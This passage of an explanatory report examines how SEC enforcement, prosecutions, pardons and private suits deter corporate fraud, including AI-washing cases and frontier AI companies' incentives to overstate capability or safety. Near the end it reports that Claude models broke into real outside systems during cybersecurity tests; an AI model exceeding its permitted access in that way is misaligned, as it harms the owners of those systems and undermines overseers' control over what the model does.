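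The SEC could still seek penalties, disgorgement and a ban from office, because those depend on the fraud and not on the accounts. But it would have to investigate and prove its case, which an automatic clawback does not require. In fiscal 2025, for example, it accused the drug company Allarity Therapeutics of concealing harsh criticism from the Food and Drug Administration about a drug's prospects of approval. The company agreed to pay $2.5 million. The allegations concerned what investors had heard about the drug, and a company can correct such statements without changing any figures in its accounts.

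Boards can adopt broader clawback policies than the law requires. Pearl Meyer's *Designing and Implementing Executive Compensation Clawbacks* (2025) describes a second policy alongside the compulsory one as common. Directors could write that second policy to cover false statements about a product or its safety, but they would also decide whether to enforce it against their own chief executive.

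## How much do SEC cases and prosecutions deter?

When the SEC punishes an executive, it hopes to deter others. This effect is hard to measure because the SEC chooses its targets. If an industry has many cases, punishment may have failed to deter misconduct there, or the SEC may have investigated that industry more closely. Researchers have therefore looked for differences in enforcement that have little to do with how honest the companies are.

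### Companies near an SEC office

One such difference is distance from an SEC office. SEC staff regard travel as a significant cost, so they investigate nearby companies more often. Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, studied 331 US companies that corrected their past earnings downward between January 1997 and June 2002. They compared each county's share of these companies with its share of all public companies. The SEC had opened its last new office in 1954, so it had not chosen its office locations in response to the misreporting of the 1990s.

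Misreporting was less common near SEC offices. Of the counties with the least misreporting for their size, 49% were within 100 km of an SEC office, compared with 27% of those with the most. More scrutiny near the offices should have exposed more false accounts there, so weak detection is unlikely to explain the low numbers.

Kedia and Rajgopal's best-known figure is that counties more than 100 km from an SEC office were three and a half times as likely to have a restatement. This appears to rest on a mismatch of units. They estimate that counties near an office had about 0.1 fewer restatements each, then divide that by 0.028, the number of restatements per company. The study's 985 counties had 331 restatements, or about 0.34 each, so the reduction is closer to a third, which is still large.

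Counties with more than two past cases also had less misreporting, but one or two cases made no significant difference. Executives may need to see repeated enforcement before they take it seriously. Kedia and Rajgopal acknowledge that the SEC may instead have already removed the county's few dishonest managers.

A change in the SEC's organisation provides a better test, because it allows a comparison of the same companies before and after. In April 2007 the agency promoted six district offices to regional offices, which then gained staff and money and opened more cases. Weber, Xu and Zhang found that companies in those areas reduced their earnings management (the use of accounting choices to make profits look better or steadier) relative to companies elsewhere, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?* (2026).

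They also took fewer risks. Spending on research and development fell by 6%, and share prices became up to 4.5% less volatile, according to Koon (2026), in *Study: SEC reorganization, scrutiny may reduce corporate risk-taking*. Managers have less to fear from a risky project if they can disguise its failure in the accounts, so closer scrutiny may make them more cautious. This is a drawback of deterrence, though the research does not show that it outweighs the benefit. The financial crisis began soon after the reorganisation and may have affected the regions differently.

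*It is Easy to Be Brave from a Safe Distance* found that after the SEC closed its Houston and Seattle offices, illegal insider trading increased at companies whose nearest office had been one of those two. Insider trading is a different offence from misleading investors, but the result fits the other findings that people behave worse when the regulator moves away.

### When the SEC punishes a competitor

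Action against one company may also deter executives at its rivals. Jennings, Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *The Deterrence Effects of SEC Enforcement and Class Action Litigation*, studied discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. After the SEC or private investors took action against one company, others in its industry reduced these accruals by 14% to 22% of their average return on assets. For a company that normally earns $5 on every $100 of assets, that means reporting about $0.70 to $1.10 less profit per $100.

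Isolated cases had no effect on the rest of the industry. Private suits did have an effect, which counts in favour of class actions even though executives rarely pay the settlements. But discretionary accruals are usually legal, and aggressive ones tend to reverse in later years without SEC action, so some of the fall in accruals might have happened anyway.

Cases within an industry often come in waves. In *Enforcement Waves and Spillovers*, Choi, Karpoff and colleagues (2023) collected 1,286 SEC and Justice Department actions over false accounts and poor financial controls from 1978 to 2015. For each industry, they randomly reassigned the dates 1,000 times to see how much bunching would occur by chance. They counted a two-year period as part of a wave if it had more bunching than 95% of the random results. They found 27 waves in 21 industries. In the microchip industry, for example, 24 cases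 came to light between August 2004 and January 2008.

On the day the first misconduct in a wave became public, shares in the company involved fell by an average of 19.3% relative to the market, and shares in the rest of its industry fell by 0.3%. Investors evidently thought other companies might be caught next and had some idea which ones. Over the six months after a case early in a wave, shares in companies that were later caught fell by 9.6%, compared with 3.3% for companies that were never caught. Cases outside waves had no significant effect on competitors' shares.

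These results show that a case can change investors' estimates of the detection probability. Executives can see the same share prices, so they may revise their estimates too. But the results do not show that anyone behaved more honestly. Choi and colleagues did check whether companies caught late in a wave were more likely to have reported themselves. About 11% had, compared with 7% of those caught early, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

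Waves of enforcement also tend to come after violations have clustered in an industry. Of 25 such clusters, 18 preceded a wave in the same industry, by an average of 17 months. An executive who starts lying because competitors are lying may see no punishment until well after she has begun.

Stronger evidence on conduct comes from a 2015 study by Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, summarised by Choi and colleagues. When one company restated its earnings, others in its industry became more likely to start managing theirs, perhaps because they had learned what a competitor was getting away with. This did not happen when the restating company faced an SEC case or a private lawsuit. Punishment in that study stopped the practice from spreading, which is a smaller effect than making an industry honest.

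*Deterrence or Displacement?*, however, found that after an SEC case, insiders at other companies in the industry traded more just before earnings announcements, when their information advantage over the public is greatest. On balance, sustained enforcement seems to restrain aggressive accounting, but a single case does little. Almost all of this research concerns company accounts, so it is weaker evidence about false claims for a product like Pellam's scanner.

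### Why fraud survives each reform

Hail, Tahoun and Wang studied corporate scandals around the world from 1800 to 2015 and found that new regulation tended to follow scandals, but that more scandals also tended to follow new regulation. If enforcement works, repeated reforms should instead have made fraud rare.

*Everlasting Fraud* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of how fraud can keep recurring even without lazy regulators or small penalties. In the model, a manager decides each period how much to exaggerate, and a regulator decides how much to spend on checking. As undetected exaggeration builds up, investors become less sure what the company is worth and give more weight to each new report. The manager then gains more by inflating the report, but the regulator also gains more by exposing the truth, so it checks harder. Eventually the manager holds back because the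 risk is too great, or the regulator catches the company. Once the accounts are clean, further checking has little value, so the regulator moves its resources elsewhere and exaggeration starts again.

When there are several companies, the regulator concentrates on the worst offender. Suppose three firms have inflated their assets by 12%, 6% and 2%. The regulator watches the first closely, which restrains it, while the other two can exaggerate more freely and begin to catch up. Enforcement therefore brings the firms' levels of fraud closer together, which helps to produce waves of fraud.

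Fang and colleagues fitted the model to US data from 1999 to 2017. Their estimates imply that managers face penalties nearly three times the size of the detected fraud and that checking costs the regulator relatively little. Even so, the chance of detection in any given quarter is only about 0.7% to 0.9%, and by the time a company is caught, the exaggeration has reached 11% of its assets.

The model helps explain why harsher penalties alone might not eliminate fraud, but it assumes the regulator can spend as much as it thinks worthwhile. The SEC depends on Congress for its budget, and Choi and colleagues found that the agency brought more cases when its budget grew. Some fraud may persist because the SEC could not afford to pursue it. The model also assumes that managers calculate what they could gain or lose from every lie, which many may not do.

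### Small lies that grow

In *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting* (2012), Schrand and Zechman read the SEC's accounts of misstatements at 49 companies. In 13 cases, including Enron, the evidence suggested deliberate fraud for personal gain. The other 36 seemed to begin with an executive who made an optimistic judgement or a minor exaggeration and expected better results to make up for it. When those results did not come, the executive told a larger lie to hide the earlier misstatement.

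Suppose a company makes a steady profit of $100 million a year, but investors expect it to report $4 million more each year. If its chief executive closes the gap by counting some of next year's sales early, next year's gap will be larger.

| Year | True profit | Profit reported | Taken from the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | $104m | $4m |
| 2 | $100m | $108m | $12m |
| 3 | $100m | $112m | $24m |

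She starts the second year $4 million short because she has already used those sales, and she needs another $8 million to show growth. In the third year she takes six times as much as in the first. Had she reported honestly in year one, she would have missed expectations by $4 million, but by year three she would have to report $88 million when investors expect $112 million, and probably explain why.

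The threat of prison may do little to deter an executive early or late in this process. At first she does not think she is committing fraud, so the penalty seems irrelevant. Later she understands the danger, but stopping would expose what she has already done. Penalties that rise steeply with the size of the fraud give her some reason to stop early, if she recognises what is happening.

Schrand and Zechman found that neither bad luck nor poor supervision explained these cases well, because similar companies had similar changes in their underlying earnings afterwards and similar boards on the usual measures. The executives may have been overconfident. Their companies were hiring despite declining performance, which suggests real optimism, but the executives' education and other personal traits did not differ clearly from those of executives elsewhere. Overconfidence predicted SEC accounting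 cases in two larger samples, although one of these had only eight such cases among 92 technology companies.

The division between 13 frauds and 36 lesser cases is based on how the SEC described the conduct. The SEC often settles, and a settlement may describe the conduct more mildly than the evidence would justify, so some of the 36 may have been more deliberate than they appear.

Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor, spent seven years talking and writing to nearly 50 convicted executives, including Madoff, according to ProMarket. They did not usually weigh costs and benefits carefully before breaking the law, according to the publisher's description of his book *Why They Do It*. One chapter takes its title from the remark "I never once thought of the costs versus rewards." Soltes attributes their crimes to poor intuition more than to poor reasoning.

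This is a serious problem for Becker's account of crime, but the interviews can't show that penalties fail to deter. Soltes was interviewing convicted people, so he could not have met anyone whom the threat of prison had kept honest. His interviewees may also prefer to remember their crimes as lapses of attention rather than calculated thefts. His evidence is more useful for explaining why penalties don't deter some people than for estimating how many.

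For executives like these, the timing of detection probably matters more than the size of the penalty. If one of Pellam's directors had asked to see the test results before Hadley first used the 98% figure, she might have corrected it while that was still easy to do.

### The SEC's record since 2023

The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down from 784 in fiscal 2023 and the fewest since 1991, according to The Straits Times' *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (2026).

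The figures in the table come from WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Totals from other sources can differ, partly because the SEC counts more than new investigations. The 456 actions in fiscal 2025 included 69 follow-on proceedings, which bar or suspend people after a conviction or court order, and 84 cases against companies that were late with their filings. Standalone actions, which exclude both, fell from 501 in fiscal 2023 to 303 in 2025 and 235 in 2026. The 2025 dollar figure leaves out an old Ponzi scheme judgment and amounts that other proceedings had already covered.

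| Fiscal year | All actions | Civil penalties | Disgorgement and interest | Returned to investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 583 | $2.1bn | $6.1bn | $345m |
| 2025 | 456 | $1.3bn | $1.4bn | $262m |
| 2026 | 348 | $343m | $752m | $731m |

Most of the decline came when the administration changed. The SEC had filed 58% of its fiscal 2025 actions before President Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2025, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026). That leaves about 190 actions for the remaining eight months, or 23 a month. The pace recovered slightly in fiscal 2026, to an average of 29 a month.

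Cases against public companies fell further, dropping 71% from 56 in fiscal 2025 to 16 in fiscal 2026, the fewest since at least fiscal 2010. Randall (2026), in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, reports these figures from data collected by Cornerstone Research and New York University. Only 63% of the defendants who settled had to pay anything, compared with an average of 92% between 2017 and 2025.

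About half of the 16 cases concerned what companies had told investors, up from 39% the year before, but the number of such cases fell from about 22 to eight. If the chance of a government sanction for fraud fell in the same proportion, the earlier range of 13% to 27% would become roughly 5% to 10%. The sanction needed to remove the profit from a $6 million fraud would then rise from $23–45 million to $60–125 million. This estimate is weak because it relies on a single year with so few cases, but it shows how much larger penalties would have to be to make up for the lost cases.

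Accounting cases show a similar drop. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* counts 10 in calendar 2025, four of them after Paul Atkins became chairman in April. The SEC brought 17 in the comparable part of Jay Clayton's first year as chairman and 30 in the comparable part of Gary Gensler's.

### The argument over fewer cases

Atkins and his enforcement director, David Woodcock, reject the idea that a good year is one with many cases. The SEC's release for fiscal 2025, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), criticizes the agency's past use of resources to seek publicity and raise case counts. Case targets can lead staff to prefer quick, minor cases. Researchers have found that enforcement filings jump every September, just before the fiscal year ends, and that the jump is larger when the total is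 below the previous year's.

Some of the missing cases probably did little to deter fraud. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) notes that the agency stopped bringing cases over employees' use of unapproved messaging apps and over cryptocurrency sales that involved no fraud. The SEC wants to concentrate on fraud, market manipulation and harm to ordinary investors, and to charge individuals. It is also setting up an office that will use AI to spot suspicious patterns sooner.

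The shift towards individuals has had mixed results so far. A larger share of public company cases named individuals in fiscal 2026 than in any of the previous ten years. But across all standalone actions, the share charging individuals stayed at about two-thirds from 2025 to 2026, and the number fell from roughly 200 to 157 because there were fewer actions overall. The SEC returned $731 million to investors in fiscal 2026, nearly three times the previous year's total, but this may owe more to earlier enforcement because the SEC often distributes money years after it wins a case.

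Critics see a retreat in SEC enforcement. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who is likely to lead the Senate Banking Committee from January 2027, has promised that Democrats will examine whether the SEC is protecting the public or the president's wealthy friends. Many enforcement staff left the agency in 2025 and 2026, but Woodcock told Reuters that he is now comfortable with staffing and that the agency can do more with less.

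The critics' best argument comes from the research on competitors. If isolated cases do not change how other companies in an industry report, eight disclosure cases spread across the economy are unlikely to change much. The SEC could answer that a few well-chosen cases against senior people would attract more attention than many small ones. In a similar test, Jennings and colleagues found that cases against more prominent companies deterred competitors more only when private investors also sued.

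Hadley's risk may have changed less than these figures imply. She has committed fraud in the sale of securities, and such cases remain a large part of the SEC's work. But her victims are investment funds, and the agency's leaders say they care most about ordinary savers.

Nobody can yet tell whether fraud has increased. The frauds that come to light have usually lasted two or three years, so most of those that began in 2025 are probably still hidden. The number of SEC cases can't show the trend either, because a less active agency brings fewer cases regardless of how much fraud there is. Restatements, class actions and whistleblower tips would be better signs, but each has delays and distortions.

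Executives may also expect the present approach to end. The SEC usually has at least five years to bring a case, as Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025* (2026) points out, so new leaders could pursue lies told today. A careful executive would take that into account, but one who expects to sell her shares soon and gives little thought to later years would not.

### Why senior executives seldom go to prison

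Prison is the penalty that no company or insurer can take on for an executive, but few senior executives face it. In *Why Have No High-level Executives Been Prosecuted?*, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2014) contrasts the lack of charges against the people who ran the banks after the 2008 financial crisis with earlier scandals, when prosecutors convicted prominent figures such as the junk bond financier Michael Milken.

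Prosecutors often say that they cannot prove intent. In a large company, an engineer may know the test results, a marketing manager may write the claim, and a chief executive may repeat it from a briefing note. Even if the claim is false, the people who made it may not have known. A criminal conviction also requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than in an SEC case.

Rakoff found this excuse "unconvincing", according to Harvard Law School's *Main Injustice*. He thought prosecutors had prioritized other work, such as insider trading and Ponzi schemes, where the evidence is easier to assemble. A corporate lawyer replied in The New York Review of Books that Rakoff had left out the one case over mortgage securities that went to trial, against executives of a Bear Stearns hedge fund. The jury acquitted them on all charges. One acquittal shows that these cases were hard to win,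 but it doesn't show that all the others would have failed.

Rakoff's deeper explanation is that prosecutors had spent 30 years shifting their focus from individuals to companies. They often use a deferred prosecution agreement, in which a company pays, promises to reform and avoids a conviction if it complies. In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), the law professor Brandon Garrett found that prosecutors charged no individual employees in about two-thirds of these deals. The journalist Jesse Eisinger adds in *The Chickenshit Club* (2017) that Justice Department lawyers became afraid to lose after some embarrassing defeats and came to prefer settlements.

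These explanations apply best to large organisations. Founders are easier to convict because they tend to make the claims themselves and know the product well. Of the people the government pursued over false accounts, 28% faced criminal charges, so prison is a real danger once an investigation begins.

In November 2022, for example, a judge sentenced Elizabeth Holmes to just over 11 years in prison. Hadley, who earns $2 million a year, would lose about $22.5 million in pay over a sentence of that length. But if her chance of prosecution is 4% to 8%, as estimated earlier, her expected loss is only about $0.9 million to $1.8 million, against a $6 million gain. This estimate leaves out the value of her freedom, which could be much greater. It also assumes that prosecution always ends in such a sentence, which overstates the threat.

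### Pardons

An executive convicted of fraud may still serve no prison time. In October 2022, a jury convicted Trevor Milton, the founder of the electric and hydrogen truck developer Nikola, of defrauding investors with false claims about the company's technology. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison, but he remained free during his appeal, and President Trump pardoned him in March 2025 before he had served any of the sentence. The court had not yet ruled on prosecutors' request that he pay shareholders about $680 million.

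Juries convicted both Holmes and Milton of fraud for exaggerating what a new machine could do. Holmes went to prison, but Milton was pardoned, which makes it harder for other founders to predict their own punishment. If a founder thought she had a one in four chance of being pardoned before serving any time, her expected prison time would fall by a quarter. Most executives have no reason to expect clemency, but those with money and political connections may think their chances are better, and they often have the most to gain from a large fraud.

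House Democrats have counted about $1.7 billion in financial obligations lifted by clemency since January 2025, across all kinds of offence. Courts had not yet imposed about $700 million of this, so victims or the government might have received that money, but nobody owed it yet. The White House has defended its clemency decisions as relief for people whom earlier prosecutors treated unfairly, and Trump said Milton was singled out for supporting him.

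A pardon does not restore a lost job, stop investors from suing, or affect state charges. State charges matter more to an executive who expects federal leniency, but state prosecutors have fewer resources for complex securities cases.

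## How have false claims about AI been punished?

AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about how a company uses AI or what its AI can do. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* traces the term to "greenwashing", which means exaggerating how good a product is for the environment. The SEC and federal prosecutors have brought AI washing cases since 2024, under the same fraud laws they used against Holmes and Milton.

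### AI that did little or none of the work

The first two cases, both against investment advisers, came in March 2024. Delphia, a Toronto firm, claimed to feed its clients' data into AI that could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". According to the SEC (2024), Delphia had made such claims since 2019 but did not have that capability. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. The SEC announced no charges against anyone who ran the firms.

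The case against Albert Saniger is more serious. He founded Nate, a private company that promised its app could complete a purchase on any retail website with one tap. He raised over $42 million by telling investors that AI handled the purchases without human involvement, according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). He allegedly claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%.

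Prosecutors say Nate's true automation rate was effectively zero. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre entered the orders by hand. Nate had acquired some AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but the technology never completed purchases reliably.

Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate, told staff the figure was a trade secret, and had workers process investors' orders first so that the app would seem to run smoothly. If prosecutors can prove this, it will be strong evidence of scienter, because people seldom hide a number they think is good.

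A news article exposed the claims in June 2022. Nate then shut down after failing to close its next funding round, according to Nisli's commentary for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. The government charged Saniger in April 2025, almost three years after the article.

Nate's former CEO has pleaded not guilty to one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that the terms of his $250,000 bond let him live in Spain. In mid-2026 he was still awaiting trial, with pretrial motions due in September and a court conference set for November 5. The SEC's civil suit has moved more slowly because the agency had to serve him with the papers in Spain. Quinn Emanuel describes his case as the first over AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

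### Invented trading software

Ramil Palafox ran Praetorian Group International, which sold memberships in what he described as an AI platform for trading cryptocurrencies and foreign exchange. Nisli reports that no such platform existed. Palafox promised returns of 0.5% to 3% a day. Even at the lowest rate, $1,000 would grow to about $6,200 in a year if all returns were reinvested. Palafox was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones.

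The SEC says the CEO of Praetorian Group International raised about $198 million and misused more than $57 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Praetorian Group International CEO sentenced to 20 years in prison* puts the amount raised at more than $201 million, from at least 90,000 people who lost at least $62.7 million. He spent about $3 million of the money raised on 20 luxury vehicles. In February 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

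Palafox's sentence is weak evidence of how courts treat false claims about AI. The Justice Department's announcement describes a bitcoin fraud and does not mention AI. He would probably have received a similar sentence if he had attributed his fictitious profits to human traders.

The SEC has since brought several similar cases. In May 2026 it sued Nathan Fuller, a Texan who had raised about $12.3 million from roughly 150 people for AI trading bots. Financial Express' *Who is Nathan Fuller?* reports the SEC's allegations that the software had none of the AI he described, and that he spent only about 3% of the money on cryptocurrency and took at least $6.2 million for himself. In September the agency sued the operators of two more supposed trading platforms, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro. Cryptoaiml claimed that its AI trading signals were 98% accurate, but the SEC says the platform made no trades.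 Both platforms' operators are probably overseas, so the agency may never collect a penalty.

### Real companies that exaggerated

GenesisAI was a Miami start-up that planned to run an online marketplace for AI models. It built a product and raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people, mostly small investors. According to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2026), the company showed investors a graph in late 2019 of revenue rising to $250 million in 2024. Its 2024 revenue was about $40,000, mostly from a tool for sending bulk email.

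GenesisAI advertised "over 25 partnerships", which were non-binding memoranda. Its stated valuation rose from $7.5 million in 2019 to $204 million in 2022. Archil Cheishvili, the founder and chief executive, calculated the later figure himself by comparing GenesisAI with companies that were much further ahead. The company's revenue in 2022 was about $8,000, most of it from hosting a conference.

The SEC accused Cheishvili only of negligence, under a provision of the Securities Act of 1933 that, unlike Rule 10b-5, does not require scienter. It said he should have known that the forecasts had no reasonable basis, and it brought the case despite a note on the graph that the forecast was "not guaranteed". According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), he agreed in August 2026 to pay $50,000 in disgorgement, $9,184.53 in interest and a $50,000 penalty, without admitting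 the allegations. The SEC had also sought an officer-and-director bar, but the announced settlement does not include one.

In a similar earlier settlement, the founder of Destiny Robotics had promised investors a humanoid robot companion for the home. She paid a $50,000 penalty, nearly $13,000 in profits and about $1,400 in interest, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Company Settles With SEC for Allegedly Misleading Investors* (2024).

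The former chief executive of Kubient, a listed advertising company, was sentenced to a year and a day in prison after the company made false claims about a real AI product. The product was software that detected when bots, and not people, were viewing advertisements. Kubient's offering documents said that the software had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had analysed no actual data. The former chief executive pleaded guilty in a criminal case that concerned an accounting fraud, so his sentence was not only for the claims about AI.

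### How the sanctions compare

| Company | Claim | What the government says was true | Sum raised | Sanction on a named person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | AI used clients' data to pick investments | It had no such AI | None announced | None (firm paid $225,000) |
| Global Predictions | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | None announced | None (firm paid $175,000) |
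| GenesisAI | Revenue would reach $250m in 2024 | Revenue was about $40,000 | $5.3m | Cheishvili paid about $109,000 |
| Nate | AI completed 93% to 97% of purchases | AI completed almost none | $42m | Saniger was awaiting trial in mid-2026 |
| Praetorian | AI traded for members | No platform existed | $198m | Palafox received 20 years in prison |

Cheishvili's payment was about 2% of what GenesisAI raised, but most of that money went to the company. His own known gain was the roughly $51,000 he made by selling some of his shares. He paid about twice that gain, as Hadley would, so the sanction would remove the expected profit only if the chance of detection were at least 47%. This leaves out his salary, which investors' money may have helped to pay.

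So far, people who made up a product and took investors' money have faced prison, while those who exaggerated have paid small settlements. This pattern rests on very few cases, and the amounts involved may explain some of the difference. Palafox raised nearly 40 times as much as GenesisAI, and judges give longer sentences when victims lose more, whatever the lie was about.

The Nate case should be more informative, because prosecutors accuse Saniger of a large and deliberate lie but not of stealing the money. Holmes received more than 11 years in prison for that kind of fraud. If a jury convicts Saniger, proof that an executive knew a claim was false may matter more than whether they stole anything.

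### Private suits

Investors have sued over AI far more often than the SEC has. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025, and 15 in the first half of 2026. The 2026 filings were 13% of the main types of securities class action filed in that half-year, but they accounted for 73% of the market value that the sued companies lost when the alleged truth came out. That share overstates what is at stake in court, because it includes price falls unrelated to the allegations.

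Many of these suits aren't about AI washing. Five of the latest 15, for example, concern data centres. *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (Shah, Riper and Nasta, 2026) also found suits over undisclosed risks and failed algorithms.

A suit against Tempus AI, a medical technology company, shows how lawyers build such a complaint. They choose a period during which the share price was allegedly too high, in this case August 6, 2024 to May 27, 2025. The next day, the short seller Spruce Point published a critical report and the shares fell by about 19%, which gave investors a loss to claim.

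The lawyers then list what the company said in that period and explain why each statement was misleading. Tempus had promoted its AI and the total value of its contracts. According to the American Bar Association (2026), the investors alleged that this total included deals with related parties and sums that customers had not committed to pay. They also alleged that Tempus had overstated its AI, citing the short seller's report.

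Spruce Point stood to gain from its criticism, so its report was weak evidence by itself. Outsiders can also rarely show what executives knew. In October 2025 the lead investor dropped the case because it concluded that it lacked the information to meet the strict standard for securities complaints. The court dismissed the suit but left investors free to file again.

Investors who sue do better with inside evidence. In a Connecticut case described in Dechert's *Securities and Derivative Litigation*, former employees said that their company's health data platform had never existed, and the judge let the suit proceed. A company's specific claims are also easier to challenge than its vague ones. According to the Daily Journal, a suit against the online marketplace GigaCloud survived because it contrasted the company's factual statements about its use of AI with detailed evidence against them.

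GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, won dismissal of a suit over its AI features. Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) attributes this partly to phrases such as "we believe", which made GitLab's statements opinions. It also describes a case in which a court dismissed challenges to plain English claims but let challenges to technical versions of the same claims proceed, apparently because the judge felt unable to assess the technical terms so early in the case.

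Sources disagree about how often judges dismiss AI suits. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* describes them as less likely than other suits to fail. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026) gives figures that support this for older cases:

| Year filed | AI suits dismissed | Other suits dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 38% | 56% |
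| 2022 | 33% | 51% |

But Cornerstone counts only eight AI suits filed in 2021 and six in 2022, so these rates represent three dismissals for 2021 and two for 2022. At the rates for other suits, seven or eight of the 14 would have been dismissed instead of five. Cooley adds that judges have since dismissed AI suits more often. Law360 (2025) examined nine rulings on suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025 and found AI cases no more likely than average to survive, so any early advantage for AI suits has probably disappeared.

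### Claims made to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) launched a group of cases called Operation AI Comply in September 2024 and brought more than a dozen cases over AI washing in 2025, according to Mondaq (2026). Many recent cases concern claims made to other businesses. The FTC has also pursued suppliers that gave sellers misleading marketing material to pass on.

One of its targets was Workado, which sold software for detecting text written by AI. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC said independent testing had found 53% on general-purpose text. This case is much closer to Hadley's lie than the trading scams are, because the product worked, but far less well than the company claimed. In 2025 Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The order did not require it to pay anything, and a company that expects only an order like this has little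 reason to fear making a first false claim.

### Claims about a model that works

The SEC brought no actions focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). The case against Fuller is arguably an exception, but it was mainly about theft. The agency has recently focused on scams and a failed start-up, while investors have put far more money into companies whose AI is real.

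On October 30, 2026, during a sharp fall in technology shares, SEC enforcement director David Woodcock told Reuters that the agency was watching companies' AI disclosures. He mainly wanted investors to "know what they're getting into", and said that "enforcement will be present" when disclosures fall short. National Law Review (2026) suggests that whether companies really use AI now matters less than whether they are frank about what they spend on it and how they expect to profit. Woodcock's remarks are a warning, and the SEC has yet to show what kind of statement by a major AI developer it would challenge.

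In the existing cases, the government could check each claim against a simple fact, such as whether a platform existed or whether people or software completed the purchases. These cases offer little guidance on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, because those products work and the dispute would be about how well. Nisli notes that the line between marketing and fraud becomes unclear when a company overstates something real.

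Suppose a developer's model solves 60% of a set of engineering problems on the first attempt. The developer gives it three attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, the model fails all three 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so the developer can truthfully announce a score of about 94%. An investor who assumes one attempt per problem would be badly misled.

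This could be a half-truth, but the SEC would have to prove much more than it did against GenesisAI or Delphia. The developer might argue that researchers often report scores this way, or that it disclosed the method in a technical paper. Experts could disagree about which score better predicts how the model performs for customers. Even if a judge found the announcement misleading, the executive who made it might have seen only the higher number. If the allegations against Saniger are true, he has no such argument, because no reasonable way of counting would turn an automation rate of zero into 93%.

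Claims about safety may be even harder to test in court. If an executive says she believes a model's safeguards will prevent serious misuse, investors would have to show that she did not believe it or had left out facts that undermined it. Settlements have not clarified which claims break the law, because the companies neither admitted the SEC's allegations nor made the agency prove them.

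## What do frontier AI companies gain by overstatement, and what do they owe investors?

Investors' beliefs about a frontier AI company can bring it far more money than GenesisAI or Nate raised. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). A claim that raised the share price by 1% would have brought in another $813 million, more than twice the total civil penalties the SEC obtained in fiscal 2026.

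A frontier AI company may be tempted to overstate what its models can do or how safe they are, or to keep quiet when something goes wrong.

### Capability, safety and silence

Capability claims move investors because most of the value of these companies lies in products that do not exist yet. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options, or roughly 43 times its revenue over the previous twelve months. It had also committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). To meet such commitments, a developer needs investors and customers to believe in its next model. Efendi and colleagues found misstatements more often at companies that were raising money. That is a reason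 to examine capability claims closely, but it is not evidence that any of these companies has misled anyone.

Safety claims reassure business customers and regulators, but acting on them can slow development. Anthropic told investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors," The New Republic (2026) reports. A developer that advertised caution without practising it would gain a reputation for safety without the delay.

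An AI developer might also get away with overstatement for a long time. Airlines would eventually notice cracks that Pellam's scanner had missed, but the worst failures of an AI safeguard are rare. Suppose a developer says that its safeguard against helping to make weapons fails once in a million attempts, when the true rate is once in 10,000. If people try to get round it 1,000 times a year, a given year has about a 90% chance of passing without a failure, so customers would probably see the same clean record as if the claim were true.

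A company can withhold news of an incident without making a false statement. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times reported in 2024 that executives had told staff and the board but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. That reason may have been sound, but it was also convenient for the company, and nobody outside could assess it until the newspaper found out.

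Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, as it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A company that publishes its incidents can look more dangerous than one that had just as many and disclosed none. The number of known incidents is therefore a poor measure of safety, and each company has a reason to wait for others to disclose first.

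### Why outsiders can rarely check

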